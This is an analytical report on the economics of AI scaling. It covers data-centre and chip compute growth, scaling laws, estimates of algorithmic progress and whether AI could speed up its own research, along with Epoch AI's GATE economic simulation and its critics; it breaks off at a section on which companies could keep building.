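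Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic and Amazon's data centre in New Carlisle, Indiana, has about 1.1 gigawatts of capacity and cost $35 billion, or about $32 billion per gigawatt. At that price, the 7 gigawatts that Oracle plans to add over the next few years would cost about $220 billion, though its customers or landlords may pay for some of it. If about three-quarters of the four hyperscalers' planned capex for 2026 goes on AI, that spending would pay for around 17 gigawatts at the same price. All the AI chips counted in January 2026 needed a little over 10 gigawatts, according to The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds*. Much of the new capacity will open after 2026, because the companies pay for land and construction years before a site is ready.

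The record power capacity of a single data centre has doubled every 10 months since mid-2024, while the record computing capacity has doubled faster, every seven months, because each new site also has more efficient chips, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*.

### How fast the stock of chips is growing

Epoch AI adds up different chips by converting them into equivalents of Nvidia's H100, released in 2022, based on how many 8-bit operations each can do per second. Its growth figures differ because some cover the whole stock of chips and others cover only new sales.

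| What grew | Period | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| Total computing capacity | From 2022, in a January 2026 estimate | 3.3 times |
| Total computing capacity | 2025 | About 3 times |
| Capacity sold each quarter | 2023 | About 6 times |
| Capacity sold each quarter | From 2024, in an October 2026 estimate | 2.5 times |

The figures are consistent with one another, because a one-year surge in installations can raise the growth rate of the total stock for several years. For example, if companies install 1 unit of compute in the first year, 6 in the second, and then 2.5 times the previous year's amount each year (15, 37.5 and 93.75), the stock grows from 1 to 7, 22, 59.5 and about 153 units. It grows sevenfold, then by factors of 3.1, 2.7 and 2.6, even though additions grow at a steady rate after the second year. The surge of 2023 similarly raises the average growth rate of 3.3 times a year.

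For late 2026, annual growth of about 2.5 times is a better estimate than 3.3. Epoch AI's *AI chips* estimates that computing capacity grew 2.6-fold over a recent year. Over two years, growth at 3.3 times a year would multiply the stock by 11, compared with about 6 at 2.5 times a year. Growth in sales may have slowed further, but Epoch AI doesn't find the slowdown statistically significant and thinks it could be a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips. All these estimates are based on sales, so they include chips that don't yet have a data centre to house them.

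### How larger sales pay for better chips

Scarcity raises the price of a given chip, but each new generation delivers more performance per dollar. Epoch AI estimates that the average performance per dollar of AI chips sold rose by about 49% a year from 2023 to 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 36% to 66%. In the earlier example, twice the spending bought 1.6 times as many chips. If each chip also delivered 49% more performance for its original price, buyers would get about 2.4 times the compute.

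In 2025, spending on AI chips rose from about $120 billion to $196 billion in constant dollars, or 63%, while performance per dollar rose by 91%. Together, these increases meant that buyers purchased 3.1 times as much computing performance as in 2024, with better chips accounting for more than half of the growth. The gain in performance per dollar was unusually large because buyers switched to Nvidia's much stronger Blackwell chips. In 2024, the gain was only 23%.

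Higher spending should help bring about these improvements. If a new chip costs $5 billion to design, the design cost is $5,000 per chip if the company sells a million and $1,250 if it sells four million. Large sales can therefore justify designs and factories that a smaller market couldn't support. The investment cycle is then partly responsible for the falling cost of compute, which makes the cycle stronger than it would be if the price of compute were fixed.

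The boom's contribution to improvements in chip performance per dollar is uncertain. Performance per dollar was already doubling about every 2.5 years across chip generations from the early 2010s, long before AI companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars. Among chips purchased since 2023, it has doubled every 1.7 years, but that figure depends on which chips people bought as well as on how good the new ones were.

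Most of Nvidia's additional profit isn't going into better chips, either. Its quarterly operating expenses, which include research, rose 57% in a year to $9.2 billion, while its quarterly operating income more than doubled to $77.5 billion. In the same quarter it returned $28.1 billion to shareholders, about three times its operating expenses.

Competition could lower the cost of compute by cutting into that profit. Google's TPU v6e chip delivers about 2.5 times as much performance per dollar as Nvidia's GB300, based on what Google pays its manufacturing partners. This comparison favours Google because it excludes the margin an outside buyer would have to pay. Broadcom's shipments of TPU computing power doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026. Kress avoided a direct answer when asked whether Nvidia would accept lower margins to defend its market share against such chips.

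The measured gains may also overstate what buyers get in 2026. Epoch AI's calculation uses a single price for most chips, so it misses later price changes, and its data end before the latest increases in memory costs. Chip designers also gained a lot of speed in the past by using less precise numbers, since halving the number of bits roughly doubles a chip's speed, but they have already gone from 32 bits to 8 or 4 and have little room to go lower.

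## How much capability more compute buys

A developer with working chips can train a larger model, run more experiments, run a finished model for longer on each answer, or use models to write training data for other models. It also pays researchers and buys data from outside. Cunningham and colleagues cite estimates that researchers' salaries made up about a third of the cost of training a model, and that staff numbers at frontier developers doubled or tripled each year from 2023 to 2025. Less information is available about spending on data. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026) puts OpenAI's and Anthropic's spending in the billions of dollars, part of which buys automatically scored practice tasks for models.

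These purchases can partly replace one another. A weaker model can match a stronger one on many tasks if it reasons for longer, or if it produces a hundred answers and a checker picks the best. In an essay on this trade-off, Epoch AI models the amount of work a developer's AI systems can do as:

work ∝ I · T^c

I is inference compute and T is training compute. Epoch AI thinks c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At c = 1, a model trained with ten times the compute needs a tenth as much compute for each task. Doubling inference compute alone doubles the work done, because the developer can run twice as many copies. Doubling both kinds of compute quadruples it.

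If doubling compute lets the industry do four times as much work, it still has to sell that work. At a price elasticity of demand of 1.5, it would have to cut its price by about 60% to do so, and revenue would rise 1.6-fold. Revenue would keep pace with compute only at an elasticity of 2. Also, more thinking time can make up for weaker training only over a limited range, often a few factors of ten.

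### Why steady gains need ever larger budgets

A scaling law describes how a model's error falls as its training compute grows. For language models, the error, or loss, measures how badly the model predicts the next piece of text. It follows this pattern:

L = L₀ + kC^(−α)

C is training compute, L₀ is the error that no amount of compute can remove, and α determines how fast the rest of the error falls. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) measured an α of 0.093 for small language models. At that value, a tenfold increase in compute removes 19% of the avoidable error. If the avoidable error starts at 1, four tenfold increases bring it down to 0.81, 0.65, 0.53 and 0.42, so each increase takes ten times as much compute as the last and removes less error. Halving the avoidable error takes about 1,700 times the compute. An influential 2022 study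 by Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues, which used different data, found an α of 0.154, at which halving the avoidable error takes 90 times the compute.

Customers pay for completed tasks, and a small drop in error can make a new kind of task possible. The Epoch Capabilities Index is an attempt to measure such gains more directly by combining many benchmarks (standard tests) into one scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) scores 130 and GPT-5 (August 2025) scores 150. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the index rises by about 6.5 points each time compute grows by a factor of e (about 2.7), or about 4.5 points per doubling and 15 per tenfold increase.

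For the index to rise by 14 points a year, roughly its recent pace, effective compute must grow 8.6-fold each year. The faster a developer's algorithms improve, the less of that growth it has to buy. The table assumes that performance per dollar of chips keeps rising by 49% a year and a training run costs $200 million today.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Required yearly growth in compute | Required yearly change in spending | Cost of a training run after five years |
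|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.6 times | 5.8 times | $1.3 trillion |
| 3 times | 2.9 times | 1.9 times | $5.3 billion |
| 8.6 times | None | Falls by a third | $27 million |

The rate of algorithmic progress therefore determines whether the cycle needs more money than any investor has or needs less each year. The slope of 6.5 is uncertain because it comes from comparing models that used different amounts of compute. If the models that used more compute also had better algorithms, the comparison overstates the effect of compute.

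### How fast capability is rising

The best score on the index rose about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated*. A later Epoch AI analysis starts in September 2024, when OpenAI released the first models trained to reason at length before answering. It finds a steady rise of 14 points a year, compared with 6 for models that don't reason in this way. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June 2026, with a 90% confidence interval of 159 to 166. That interval spans about half a year of progress, so it takes several releases to tell whether the pace has changed.

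The index has risen in a straight line since 2024 while spending grew very fast, as one would expect if each point costs more than the last. But progress that is linear on this index can be much faster on another measure. METR, an organisation that tests what AI systems can do, measures how long skilled people take to do the software tasks that a model completes half the time. Its *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) gives 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and 320 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later. A correction in March lowered the values for recent models by up to 20%.

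METR's test has since reached its ceiling. In spring 2026, an early version of Claude Mythos Preview managed tasks of at least 16 hours. METR considers measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks, so the time horizon can't show whether progress sped up or slowed down after that.

### Why estimates of algorithmic progress differ so much

Epoch AI's essay on software progress collects estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency rises. Most cover pre-training, the long first stage in which a model learns to predict text. They provide little evidence about post-training, the later stages that teach it to reason and follow instructions.

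| Basis of the estimate | Yearly gain in efficiency | Uncertainty range |
|---|---|---|
| Statistical model, pre-training only (2024) | 3 times | 1.5 to 64 times |
| Statistical model, mostly pre-training (2025) | 3 times | 2 to 40 times |
| Models placed on a common capability scale (2025) | 6 times | 2 to 50 times |
| Trend lines plus the researcher's judgement (2025) | 20 times | 2 to 200 times |
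| Epoch AI's best guess, all training (2026) | 10 times | 2 to 50 times |

The ranges are wide because developers rarely disclose how much compute they use, and because models soon get nearly everything right on any one benchmark. With so few data points, simply comparing the training compute of two similarly capable models can give absurd results. GPT-5 came out a month after xAI's Grok 4, performed about as well, and used about a fifth of the training compute. At that rate, efficiency would rise more than 200 million times (5^12) in a year. A comparison between two companies mostly measures which one already had better methods.

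Even a tenfold gain in efficiency each year is hard to explain. GPT-2 and DeepSeek-V3 are almost six years apart, so this rate implies a nearly million-fold improvement between two models with fairly similar designs. To explain this, Epoch AI suggests that better training data may have contributed more than better algorithms, and that some algorithms may save more compute the more of it a developer uses.

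Dwarkesh Podcast's *Pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026) describes an experiment that separates the effects of data and model design. It combined seven model designs with seven collections of text, one of each for every year from 2019 to 2025. At the largest compute budget, the newest data cut the compute needed for a given test score 12-fold, and the newest design cut it 3.7-fold. If these gains were independent, they would multiply to 44-fold, but the measured gain of 1.57 times a year comes to 15-fold over six years, so the two overlap a good deal. Gundlach and colleagues found a similar overlap among changes in model design, which together cut compute 7.9-fold, compared with the 21.7-fold expected if their effects multiplied.

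Better data may have less of an advantage over better design in frontier models. Poor training text harms a small model more than a large one, which has the capacity to absorb more of it. Many design changes also made it possible to train very large models, a benefit that can't show up in experiments with small ones. Most of the text collections were selected from the same archive of web pages, and better selection can improve a fixed stock only so far.

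### How much of this progress depends on growing compute

Suppose an old and a new model design perform equally well with 1 unit of compute, but the new one's error falls faster as compute grows. With 100 units, the new design might match what the old one does with 1,000, and with 10,000 units, it might match what the old one does with a million. The measured efficiency gain has risen from 10-fold to 100-fold with no change to either design. A plot of this gain over time would look like steady algorithmic progress, even though larger compute budgets caused the increase.

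Gundlach and colleagues looked for this effect by comparing the Transformer, the design behind today's language models, with the LSTM, the design it replaced after 2017. The Transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than the LSTM to reach a fairly high error level, and 29 times less to reach a lower one. They then extrapolated both designs' results to the compute budgets of 2023.

| Source of the gain from 2012 to 2023 | Compute saved at 2023 budgets | Does it grow with compute? |
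|---|---|---|
| LSTM to early Transformer | 352 times | Yes |
| Better balance between model size and amount of data | 3.7 times | Yes |
| All other changes included | 2.6 times | No |
| Together | 3,360 times | Mostly |

The first two rows account for 88% of the total on a logarithmic scale, where multiplied factors add up. For a researcher with a very small budget, the same innovations cut the compute needed by a factor of perhaps 20. Gundlach and colleagues conclude that algorithmic progress has helped large developers much more than small ones, and that limits on compute could substantially slow that progress.

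The apparent speed of progress also depends on which models are compared. A hypothetical series of ever larger Transformers could all use mixture of experts, a technique that activates only part of the model for each piece of text. Their efficiency would rise by about 63% a year relative to LSTMs, but would stay at about twice that of ordinary Transformers. A fast historical trend therefore doesn't guarantee any further gain over the models developers use today.

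The main weakness of this work is its extrapolation. The largest LSTM runs used less than 10^17 operations, and 2023 budgets were about 100,000 times larger. A small error in the slope of the LSTM's curve changes the total a lot, and few researchers have tried to find the best settings for large LSTMs. The study also leaves out post-training, where much recent progress has happened. Epoch AI points out that capabilities improved in the year to early 2026 without much growth in training compute, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that nearly all progress needs larger runs and easier to explain by better data.

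Cunningham and colleagues accept that past algorithmic progress favoured large compute budgets but suggest that developers may have chosen this direction. Developers who expected compute to keep growing had good reason to look for methods that make good use of large amounts of it. If compute stopped growing, they might look for methods that get more out of small runs, as university laboratories already do.

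Some of what is counted as algorithmic progress is clearly the result of higher spending, though this evidence doesn't show that all of it is. Progress from outside the investment cycle therefore adds less than a figure of 3 or 10 times a year suggests.

### Can researchers replace compute?

If a developer can make up for scarce chips with cleverer researchers, human or artificial, its progress depends less on how much compute it can buy. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* tests whether this substitution is possible, using data on how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek responded as compute got cheaper relative to wages from 2014 to 2024. The elasticity of substitution, σ, is the percentage by which compute per researcher rises when wages rise by 1% relative to the price of compute. Compute and researchers are substitutes if σ is above 1 and complements if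 it is below 1.

The estimate was 2.58 in one version of the test and −0.10 in the other. The model doesn't allow negative values, but −0.10 is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a value of zero would mean that researchers are no use without a matching amount of compute.

The versions disagree because they count compute differently. Suppose the price of compute falls to a tenth of what it was, wages stay the same, and a company responds by giving each researcher 100 times as much compute. Compute per researcher has risen much more than its price has fallen, so σ is 2 and the inputs look like substitutes. But if the company's largest models have also become 100 times bigger, a full-scale experiment costs ten times as much as before, and each researcher can run the same number. Counted in full-scale experiments, compute per researcher hasn't changed despite the higher price, so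 σ is 0.

Which version is right depends on whether small experiments are good enough. The work on LSTMs suggests they often aren't, since the Transformer's advantage looked modest at small scale. Epoch AI cites Alex Paino, who helped train OpenAI's GPT-4.5, as saying many ideas look good at small scale but not at large. Both pieces of evidence favour the second version.

The data can't settle the matter, however. There are only 27 observations, one for each company and year. Whitfill and Wu had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third as large as training compute. This assumption fixes the number of full-scale experiments a company could run, which pushes the second estimate towards zero. The first estimate is fragile too. It falls to 0.89, just low enough to indicate complements, when Whitfill and Wu calculate the price of compute differently.

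### What developers learn from their users

Apart from bringing in revenue, deployment can also improve later models by showing developers where their current ones fail, such as when a programmer deletes a suggested line of code or a customer asks the same question again. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no estimates of how much developers spend on data, let alone of what usage data is worth.

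Data from customers may matter because much skilled work leaves no public record. A model can't learn from the web how a particular firm settles insurance claims, but it could learn from thousands of corrections by the people who settle them. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) discusses the related worry that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take years or decades to collect. If so, the developers with the most customers would have a large and growing advantage. Forethought concludes that data shortages would slow an acceleration in AI progress but not stop it.

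A larger user base helps a developer learn about rare tasks more than about overall preferences. Detecting a 51 to 49 preference for one version of a model takes roughly 10,000 ratings. A company with a million users can collect those quickly, so a company with a billion gains little here from its extra users. But if a task makes up one request in a million, the larger company may see a thousand examples a day while the smaller one sees one.

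There are signs that usage data is not decisive. OpenAI and Anthropic pay heavily for data they could otherwise get free, and Surge AI, which supplies data to the industry, had revenue of over $1 billion in 2025. Claude Fable 5 was level with or slightly ahead of OpenAI's best model on the capabilities index in June 2026, although ChatGPT has far more users. But Anthropic's customers do a lot of programming, where it is easy to check whether an answer worked, so each customer may supply more useful feedback. Firms that send confidential documents to a model may forbid the developer to train on them. A developer could measure the effect of usage data by training one version of a model with it and one without, but none seems to have published such a test.

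### Is AI research close to speeding itself up?

Cunningham and colleagues reach the research loop's threshold of 15%, above which it would accelerate on its own, in three steps.

1. Algorithmic efficiency and research effort each roughly tripled every year, so 1% more research effort eventually brings about 1% more efficiency.
2. An efficiency gain of 1% is worth as much as 1% more compute, which adds 0.065 points to the capabilities index.
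3. To keep the loop going, those 0.065 points must raise research effort by at least 1%. That is 1 / 0.065, or about 15% for each point.

The actual productivity gain per point can be estimated by comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released alongside the first version of Claude Code in February 2025, with Claude Opus 4.8, which scores 16 points more. Studies from early 2025 did not clearly show that AI made engineers faster, but in a later survey, Anthropic's staff estimated that Claude made them four times as productive. A fourfold rise over 16 points is about 9% per point (4^(1/16) ≈ 1.09), which puts the loop's strength at about 0.56, well short of 1.

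The 9% is probably too high as an average. It relies on people's estimates of their own productivity, and METR's survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times, which would be 2% to 4% per point. Faster engineering also raises total research output by a smaller factor, because experiments still take time and compute. But the recent gain per point could be higher than the average. If productivity rose to 1.5 times its starting level over the first ten points and to four times that level over the last six, the recent gain would be about 18% per point, above the threshold.

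The threshold is no more certain, because it depends on the rate of algorithmic progress. The estimates of that rate imply very different thresholds, assuming research effort tripled each year in every case.

| Yearly gain in algorithmic efficiency | Productivity gain needed per index point |
|---|---|
| 2.1 times (Gundlach and colleagues) | 23% |
| 3 times (Cunningham and colleagues) | 15% |
| 10 times (Epoch AI) | 7% |

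With Epoch AI's best guess, a 9% gain per point would be enough. But research effort may have grown faster in the years when algorithms improved tenfold, which would raise that threshold. The second step may also fail, because many algorithms may work well only in large models. Better algorithms without more compute would then add less than 0.065 points, and AI would have to raise productivity by more than 15% per point.

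Testing the threshold on individual releases isn't practical yet. Cunningham and colleagues put Claude Opus 4.8 one point above Opus 4.7, so the newer model would have to make research 15% more productive to meet the threshold. Epoch AI's more recent scores put the gap at 1.8 points, which would require an increase of nearly 30%. The models' confidence intervals also overlap. In a note on the work, METR calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft, and its researchers can't rule out a substantial acceleration.

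Evidence from research tasks is mixed. Cunningham and colleagues report that Claude Mythos Preview made better research decisions than people 64% of the time, up from 50% for Claude models released in 2025. But when METR had AI agents speed up the training of a small language model, the agents found cheap improvements at first but almost none after spending a few thousand dollars. Human experts kept finding improvements, at about $2,500 for each 1% increase in speed.

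While the loop stays below the threshold, better AI researchers make outside money more productive but don't replace it. At a strength of 0.56, the loop multiplies the progress from other inputs by about 2.3. If more staff and experiments alone would have raised efficiency by 30% a year, AI assistance increases that to nearly 70%. Investors then get more for each dollar, which gives them a reason to invest more.

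Above the threshold, a developer could for a time improve its models faster and faster on the chips it already has, and would depend less on investors. This only works if researchers are good substitutes for compute. If the two are complements, a developer with thousands of AI researchers needs far more chips to test their ideas, and depends more on investors. Running the AI researchers also takes chips. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run AI coding tools for its own staff had grown 100-fold in six months.

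## Simulating the whole cycle in one economic model

Epoch AI has tried to put every link of the cycle into one simulation of the world economy. *GATE* (2025), a paper by Ege Erdil, Andrei Potlogea and colleagues, describes a model with three modules. The first turns investment into effective compute, the second turns that compute into automated tasks, and the third turns automation into output, part of which pays for the next round of investment. Researchers can use a simulation like this to test whether a weak link slows the whole system or growth elsewhere makes up for it.

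### From investment to effective compute

Each year the simulated world divides its output between consumption and four kinds of investment: computing equipment, hardware research, software research, and ordinary capital such as factories. Research makes chips and software more efficient. For software efficiency S, the rule is:

growth rate of S = θ · R^λ · S^(−φ) · Λ(S)

R is yearly research spending, and θ is a constant that sets the starting growth rate to 70% a year. With default values of 0.14 for λ and 0.32 for φ, doubling the research budget speeds up progress by 10%, while each doubling of efficiency slows it by 20%. Λ slows progress by falling from 1 to 0 as efficiency approaches a ceiling.

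Hardware follows the same rule with its own constants. Its ceiling is 100,000 times the 2025 level, so the brake cuts its growth rate by a fifth after a tenfold improvement. The software ceiling is largely guesswork, and users of the model can set it anywhere from 50 times to 100 million times the 2025 level.

Better software helps every chip, including those already in use, but better hardware helps only new purchases. If the world has 100 units of compute and buys 50 more, a 20% improvement in hardware raises the total from 150 to 160, while the same improvement in software raises it from 150 to 180.

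Buying equipment quickly is expensive in the model, because factories and supply chains take time to expand. Compared with a world without such bottlenecks, the cost rises by a factor of:

[(1 + ax)^χ − 1] / (χax)

Here x is the year's new equipment as a share of the existing stock, a is 2 years and χ is 4. Adding a quarter to the stock costs about twice as much as it would without bottlenecks, and doubling the stock costs ten times as much. At that pace, 1% more spending buys about 0.37% more equipment. The stock also loses 30% a year to failures and obsolescence, and the heat from computing sets a final limit far above today's level.

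### From effective compute to automated tasks

The world then splits its effective compute between training and inference. Training compute accumulates in one ever-larger training run, which determines the share of the economy's tasks that AI can do. This share starts at 10% and rises in a straight line with the logarithm of training compute C:

share = 10% + 90% × (log C − log C_start) / (log C_full − log C_start)

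By default, the share of automatable tasks starts to rise at about 10^30.6 operations and reaches 100% at 10^36.5, roughly 60 billion times the effective compute of the largest training run at the start of 2025. Between those points, each tenfold increase in training compute makes about another 15% of all tasks automatable.

The distance between the two points, called the FLOP gap, comes from an earlier model Tom Davidson published in 2023, which also linked training compute to the share of tasks that AI could automate. Erdil and colleagues add the rising cost of expanding quickly and an investor who chooses how much to spend.

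An AI model can do tasks that would normally need more training compute if it uses much more inference compute. A task that normally needs ten times the training compute of the largest existing model takes 100 times the usual inference compute. The default limit is 100,000 times the usual inference compute, which is enough for tasks that normally need about 300 times the largest model's training compute.

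Inference compute also determines how many "digital workers" the economy has. Matching one person's work for a year takes 10^15 operations on the easiest task and 10^24 on the hardest. The model starts with 10^28 operations a year for inference, enough for 10 trillion digital workers on the easiest task but only 10,000 on the hardest.

### From automation to output and back

The third module combines all tasks into a single quantity of labour, N, and combines that with ordinary capital, K:

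N = [∫ n_i^ρ di]^(1/ρ)

Y = A · N^0.65 · K^0.35

Each n_i is the number of human and digital workers on task i. The parameter ρ is negative, so tasks are complements, and the ones AI can't do limit how much the others add to output. Economists call this a Baumol effect. The default value of ρ is −0.65, and the strongest complementarity the model allows is −5. Non-AI technology, A, stays constant.

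Under these equations, the table shows how much output can rise if digital workers are plentiful on every automated task and ordinary capital stays the same. Output is given as a multiple of its level when AI can do 10% of tasks.

| Share of tasks automated | Default, workers change tasks | Default, workers can't change tasks | Strongest complementarity, workers change tasks | Strongest complementarity, workers can't change tasks |
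|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1.5 | 1.3 | 1.2 | 1.03 |
| 60% | 3.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 | 1.1 |
| 90% | 38 | 9 | 5.6 | 1.3 |

In the model's default setting, displaced workers move freely into the remaining tasks. Automating 30% of tasks then raises output by about half, which means growth of roughly 23% a year if it happens within two years. If tasks are strong complements and nobody can change jobs, automating 90% of tasks raises output by only a third. These figures leave out growth in capital, so output rises more in actual runs of the model.

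An imaginary planner decides how much of this output to reinvest to maximise the lifetime welfare of one representative household. The household discounts the future by 5% a year and values each extra dollar less as it gets richer. If it will be ten times richer in ten years, a dollar now is worth giving up only if doing so adds at least $46 to consumption then. A computer finds the best plan by starting with a guess for every year's spending and adjusting the guesses until welfare stops rising.

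### The default run

The planner invests an enormous amount at the start, years before most of the benefits arrive. The launch announcement, *GATE* (Epoch AI, 2025), reports that 20% of world output goes to AI immediately. A later post, *AI and explosive growth redux* (Potlogea and Ho, 2025), puts the first year's investment at $25 trillion, or 24% of world output.

| Point in the default run | Result |
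|---|---|
| 2025 | AI investment of about $25 trillion |
| 2027 | World output grows by 23% |
| AI can do 30% of tasks | Growth can exceed 20% a year |
| AI can do 50–70% of tasks | Growth exceeds 30% a year |
| 2035 or 2040 | AI can do all tasks |

The last date comes from the economist Seth Benzell's reading of the default run in *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics*, a podcast episode with Andrey Fradkin. The shares are of tasks that AI can do, whether or not it is doing them.

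Potlogea and Ho consider 23% growth in 2027 extremely unlikely. They were surprised that growth rose so much while AI could do less than a third of tasks. They now think that Baumol effects restrain growth less than sceptics believe. The table of output multiples supports this view only if workers can change jobs or complementarity is moderate.

### Changing one assumption at a time

Benzell made automation as hard as the model allows, so that full automation takes 10^41 operations instead of 10^36.5. World growth still reached about 10% in 2030. Fradkin narrowed the FLOP gap from 55% to 40% of the distance between the largest run in 2025 and full automation. This raised the training compute needed for automation to begin about 40-fold, but delayed the surge in growth by only one year, to 2028, because the planner invests so much.

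Potlogea and Ho find that making complementarity much stronger than the default usually doesn't prevent a large acceleration within the first five years. Stronger complementarity could matter more if workers are also immobile, because in that case the table shows almost no gain from automating 30% of tasks.

Higher adjustment costs should slow the early expansion most. In the formula, when χ is 4, doubling the equipment stock in a year costs 10 times what it would without bottlenecks. That multiple rises to 24 if χ is 5 and falls to about 4 if χ is 3. The planner could respond to higher costs by spreading purchases over more years or by spending more on software, which improves existing chips without new factories, so growth would change less than chip costs.

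Epoch AI also added three optional changes to make the model's results less extreme. One reduces the payoff from research, because companies don't capture all the benefits of their discoveries. Another makes the planner uncertain how far automation can go. The third stops workers from changing tasks.

| Change from the default | Result |
|---|---|
| Research investment cut to a tenth of its effect | First-year AI investment barely changes |
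| The same, plus a 50% chance that automation stops at 30% of tasks | First-year AI investment falls from 24% to about 15% of world output |
| Both of these, and workers can't change tasks | Growth of 12% a year once AI can do 40% of tasks |

With all three changes, growth still passes 30% a year around the point of full automation. Even the 12% reached earlier matches the fastest growth of East Asian economies in the twentieth century.

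### Why actual investment is so much lower

The planner's $25 trillion for 2025 is about 60 times the four hyperscalers' total capex that year, and 34 times what they plan to spend in 2026. Potlogea and Ho explain the planner's choice by how much full automation would be worth. Workers around the world earn about $50 trillion a year, and AI that could do every task would take over much of their work. If full automation is worth $50 trillion a year and is ten years away, bringing it forward by one year is worth about $31 trillion today at a 5% discount rate, so spending $25 trillion to do that would pay off.

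A company that could keep only a tenth of the benefit would value the same year at $3 trillion, so it would spend far less than $25 trillion. This seems the most natural explanation for the gap, but Potlogea and Ho doubt it is enough, because reducing the payoff from research barely changed first-year investment.

That test is too narrow to rule out the explanation. The optional change affects only research, so the planner still gets the full social benefit of every chip. Real chip buyers get less, because competition among AI developers passes much of the value to customers. A fairer test would also reduce the return on computing equipment.

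Potlogea and Ho list other possible reasons, including expected regulation, taxes on unusually high profits, the unknown cost of robots, and investors' tendency to follow one another or assume the future will resemble the past. They also accept that the model may be wrong in ways investors can see. They can't identify the main cause, but take the result as some evidence that the world invests too little in AI. The evidence is weak, because a plan worth following if one household owned everything may lose money for each separate company.

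### Criticism from both sides

In a review that Epoch AI published, the economist Ben Golub praised the model for distinguishing hardware improvements from software improvements, and he knew of no earlier economic model that did so. His main concern was that ρ is fixed. AI that now does routine work for experts might later replace or supervise them, so they could gain from AI at first and lose from it later. Letting ρ change over time could alter the model's broad conclusions as well as its numbers.

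Golub also wanted to see how taxes, subsidies and other departures from the planner's ideal would change the results. The effect could go in either direction. Companies may research too little because others copy their discoveries, or too much because they are racing to dominate a market and don't bear the risks they create for everyone else.

Ryan Greenblatt, an AI researcher, thinks the model's forecasts are much too conservative. In Epoch AI's *Comments from Ryan*, he says it captures better than earlier work, including Davidson's, how automation earns money that pays for new chip factories. But he calls its treatment of AI research "fatal" because it effectively ignores AI that is faster or better than people. The website's most aggressive preset, meant as the 95th percentile, gave slower progress than he considers most likely.

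The equations support much of this objection. In the simulation, software research depends on how many dollars the world spends on it, and a better AI model doesn't make those dollars more productive. The simulation includes the economic loops in Cunningham and colleagues' condition for self-sustaining acceleration but leaves out the core research loop. It also leaves out compute for experiments, which take more of a developer's research compute than final training runs do. Potlogea and Ho acknowledge that in their model, software can't improve by several orders of magnitude in a year unless the whole economy grows by more than 1,000%.

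Benzell and Fradkin make the opposite objection, that the model's growth comes too fast. Before studying the model, both put the chance of more than 20% growth in 2027 at about one in a thousand, and they hardly changed their estimates afterwards. Benzell reasons that perhaps a quarter of work could be automated without new physical equipment, so to produce that much growth, even perfect AI would have to take over almost all of that work within two years. The model leaves out building robots, although its full automation includes physical work such as mining and cleaning.

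They also criticise the use of one value of ρ for every pair of tasks, which treats trimming a hedge and driving a bus as no less complementary than washing and cutting someone's hair. Benzell argues that the economy's bottlenecks come from a minority of very close complements, which an average would hide. He would also let users set the saving rate directly. If automation moves income from workers to owners of capital, future investment depends on how much those owners save, and a single household can't represent that change. Benzell and Fradkin still value the model for giving economists and AI researchers explicit assumptions to debate.

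Potlogea and Ho reply that criticism from both directions is a reason for moderate confidence, and that people who are almost certain either way are probably wrong. This is a fair argument against extreme certainty, but it doesn't make the default run more reliable. Omitting AI's effect on research and omitting robots bias the results in opposite directions, and nobody knows whether the two errors cancel out.

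### Useful for comparing assumptions, not for dates

Epoch AI says in its documentation that the results depend on the model's assumptions and are not its own forecasts. It recommends using them to study broad patterns. The runs still help to show which assumptions matter most. Doubt about how far automation can go lowers first-year investment by more than a third, while a much lower payoff from research hardly affects it.

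The dates are much less reliable because they depend on an initial surge of investment that didn't happen and on the compute needed for full automation, for which the model allows values that differ by a factor of 100 million. *GATE* also leaves out known limits on training. It cites research suggesting that delays in moving data between chips could severely restrict training runs between 10^28 and 10^31 operations. Full automation would take about 10^30 physical operations, within that range, even if software became 10,000 times more efficient and inference made up for as much missing training as possible.

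The simulation also can't produce a credit crisis. One household owns everything, so there are no loans to default on. The model has no interest rates or share prices, so the cost of capital can't jump when investors lose confidence. If a data centre earns half of what its owner expected, the household has less to consume, whereas a real owner might miss a loan payment and leave its bank with less money to lend.

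The option for uncertain investors doesn't fill this gap. It lets the planner believe that automation might stop at 30% of tasks, but full automation is actually possible in every run. The model can therefore show investors being too pessimistic, but not building far too much because AI stopped improving.

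## What happens when investment reverses

The same feedback loop that increases AI budgets can also shrink them. If investors lower their estimate of what AI will earn, share prices fall and lenders ask for higher interest. Companies that rely on outside money then order fewer chips and postpone data centres. Their suppliers sell less, which lowers investors' expectations further. This can happen even while customers use as much AI as before.

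The single-loop equations give a rough estimate of the damage. Suppose investors become permanently more cautious, so that a developer spends 10% less on chips at any given level of sales. If progress from outside the loop is steady, the developer's compute eventually settles at 0.9^(1/(1 − ab)) of what it would otherwise have been, where ab is the loop strength. The loop magnifies setbacks as well as progress, so the developer ends up with 19% less compute at a loop strength of 0.5 and 41% less at 0.8.

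Share prices can start to fall without bad news. Suppose a share is worth $60 based on the profits investors expect but trades at $100 because buyers hope to resell it for more. If they require a 10% return, the extra $40 has to grow by $4 in the next year, so they have a reason to sell if the price merely stops rising. Wang and Chen cite evidence that industries whose shares have risen sharply are more likely to crash, though their later returns aren't necessarily lower on average.

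Borrowed money speeds up the fall. An investor might own $100 of shares and owe $50 to a bank that lends at most half the shares' value. If the price drops by 20%, the shares are worth $80 and the most the investor can owe is $40. To get back within the limit, the investor has to sell $20 of shares, a quarter of the holding, into a market that is already falling.

### Which companies could keep building

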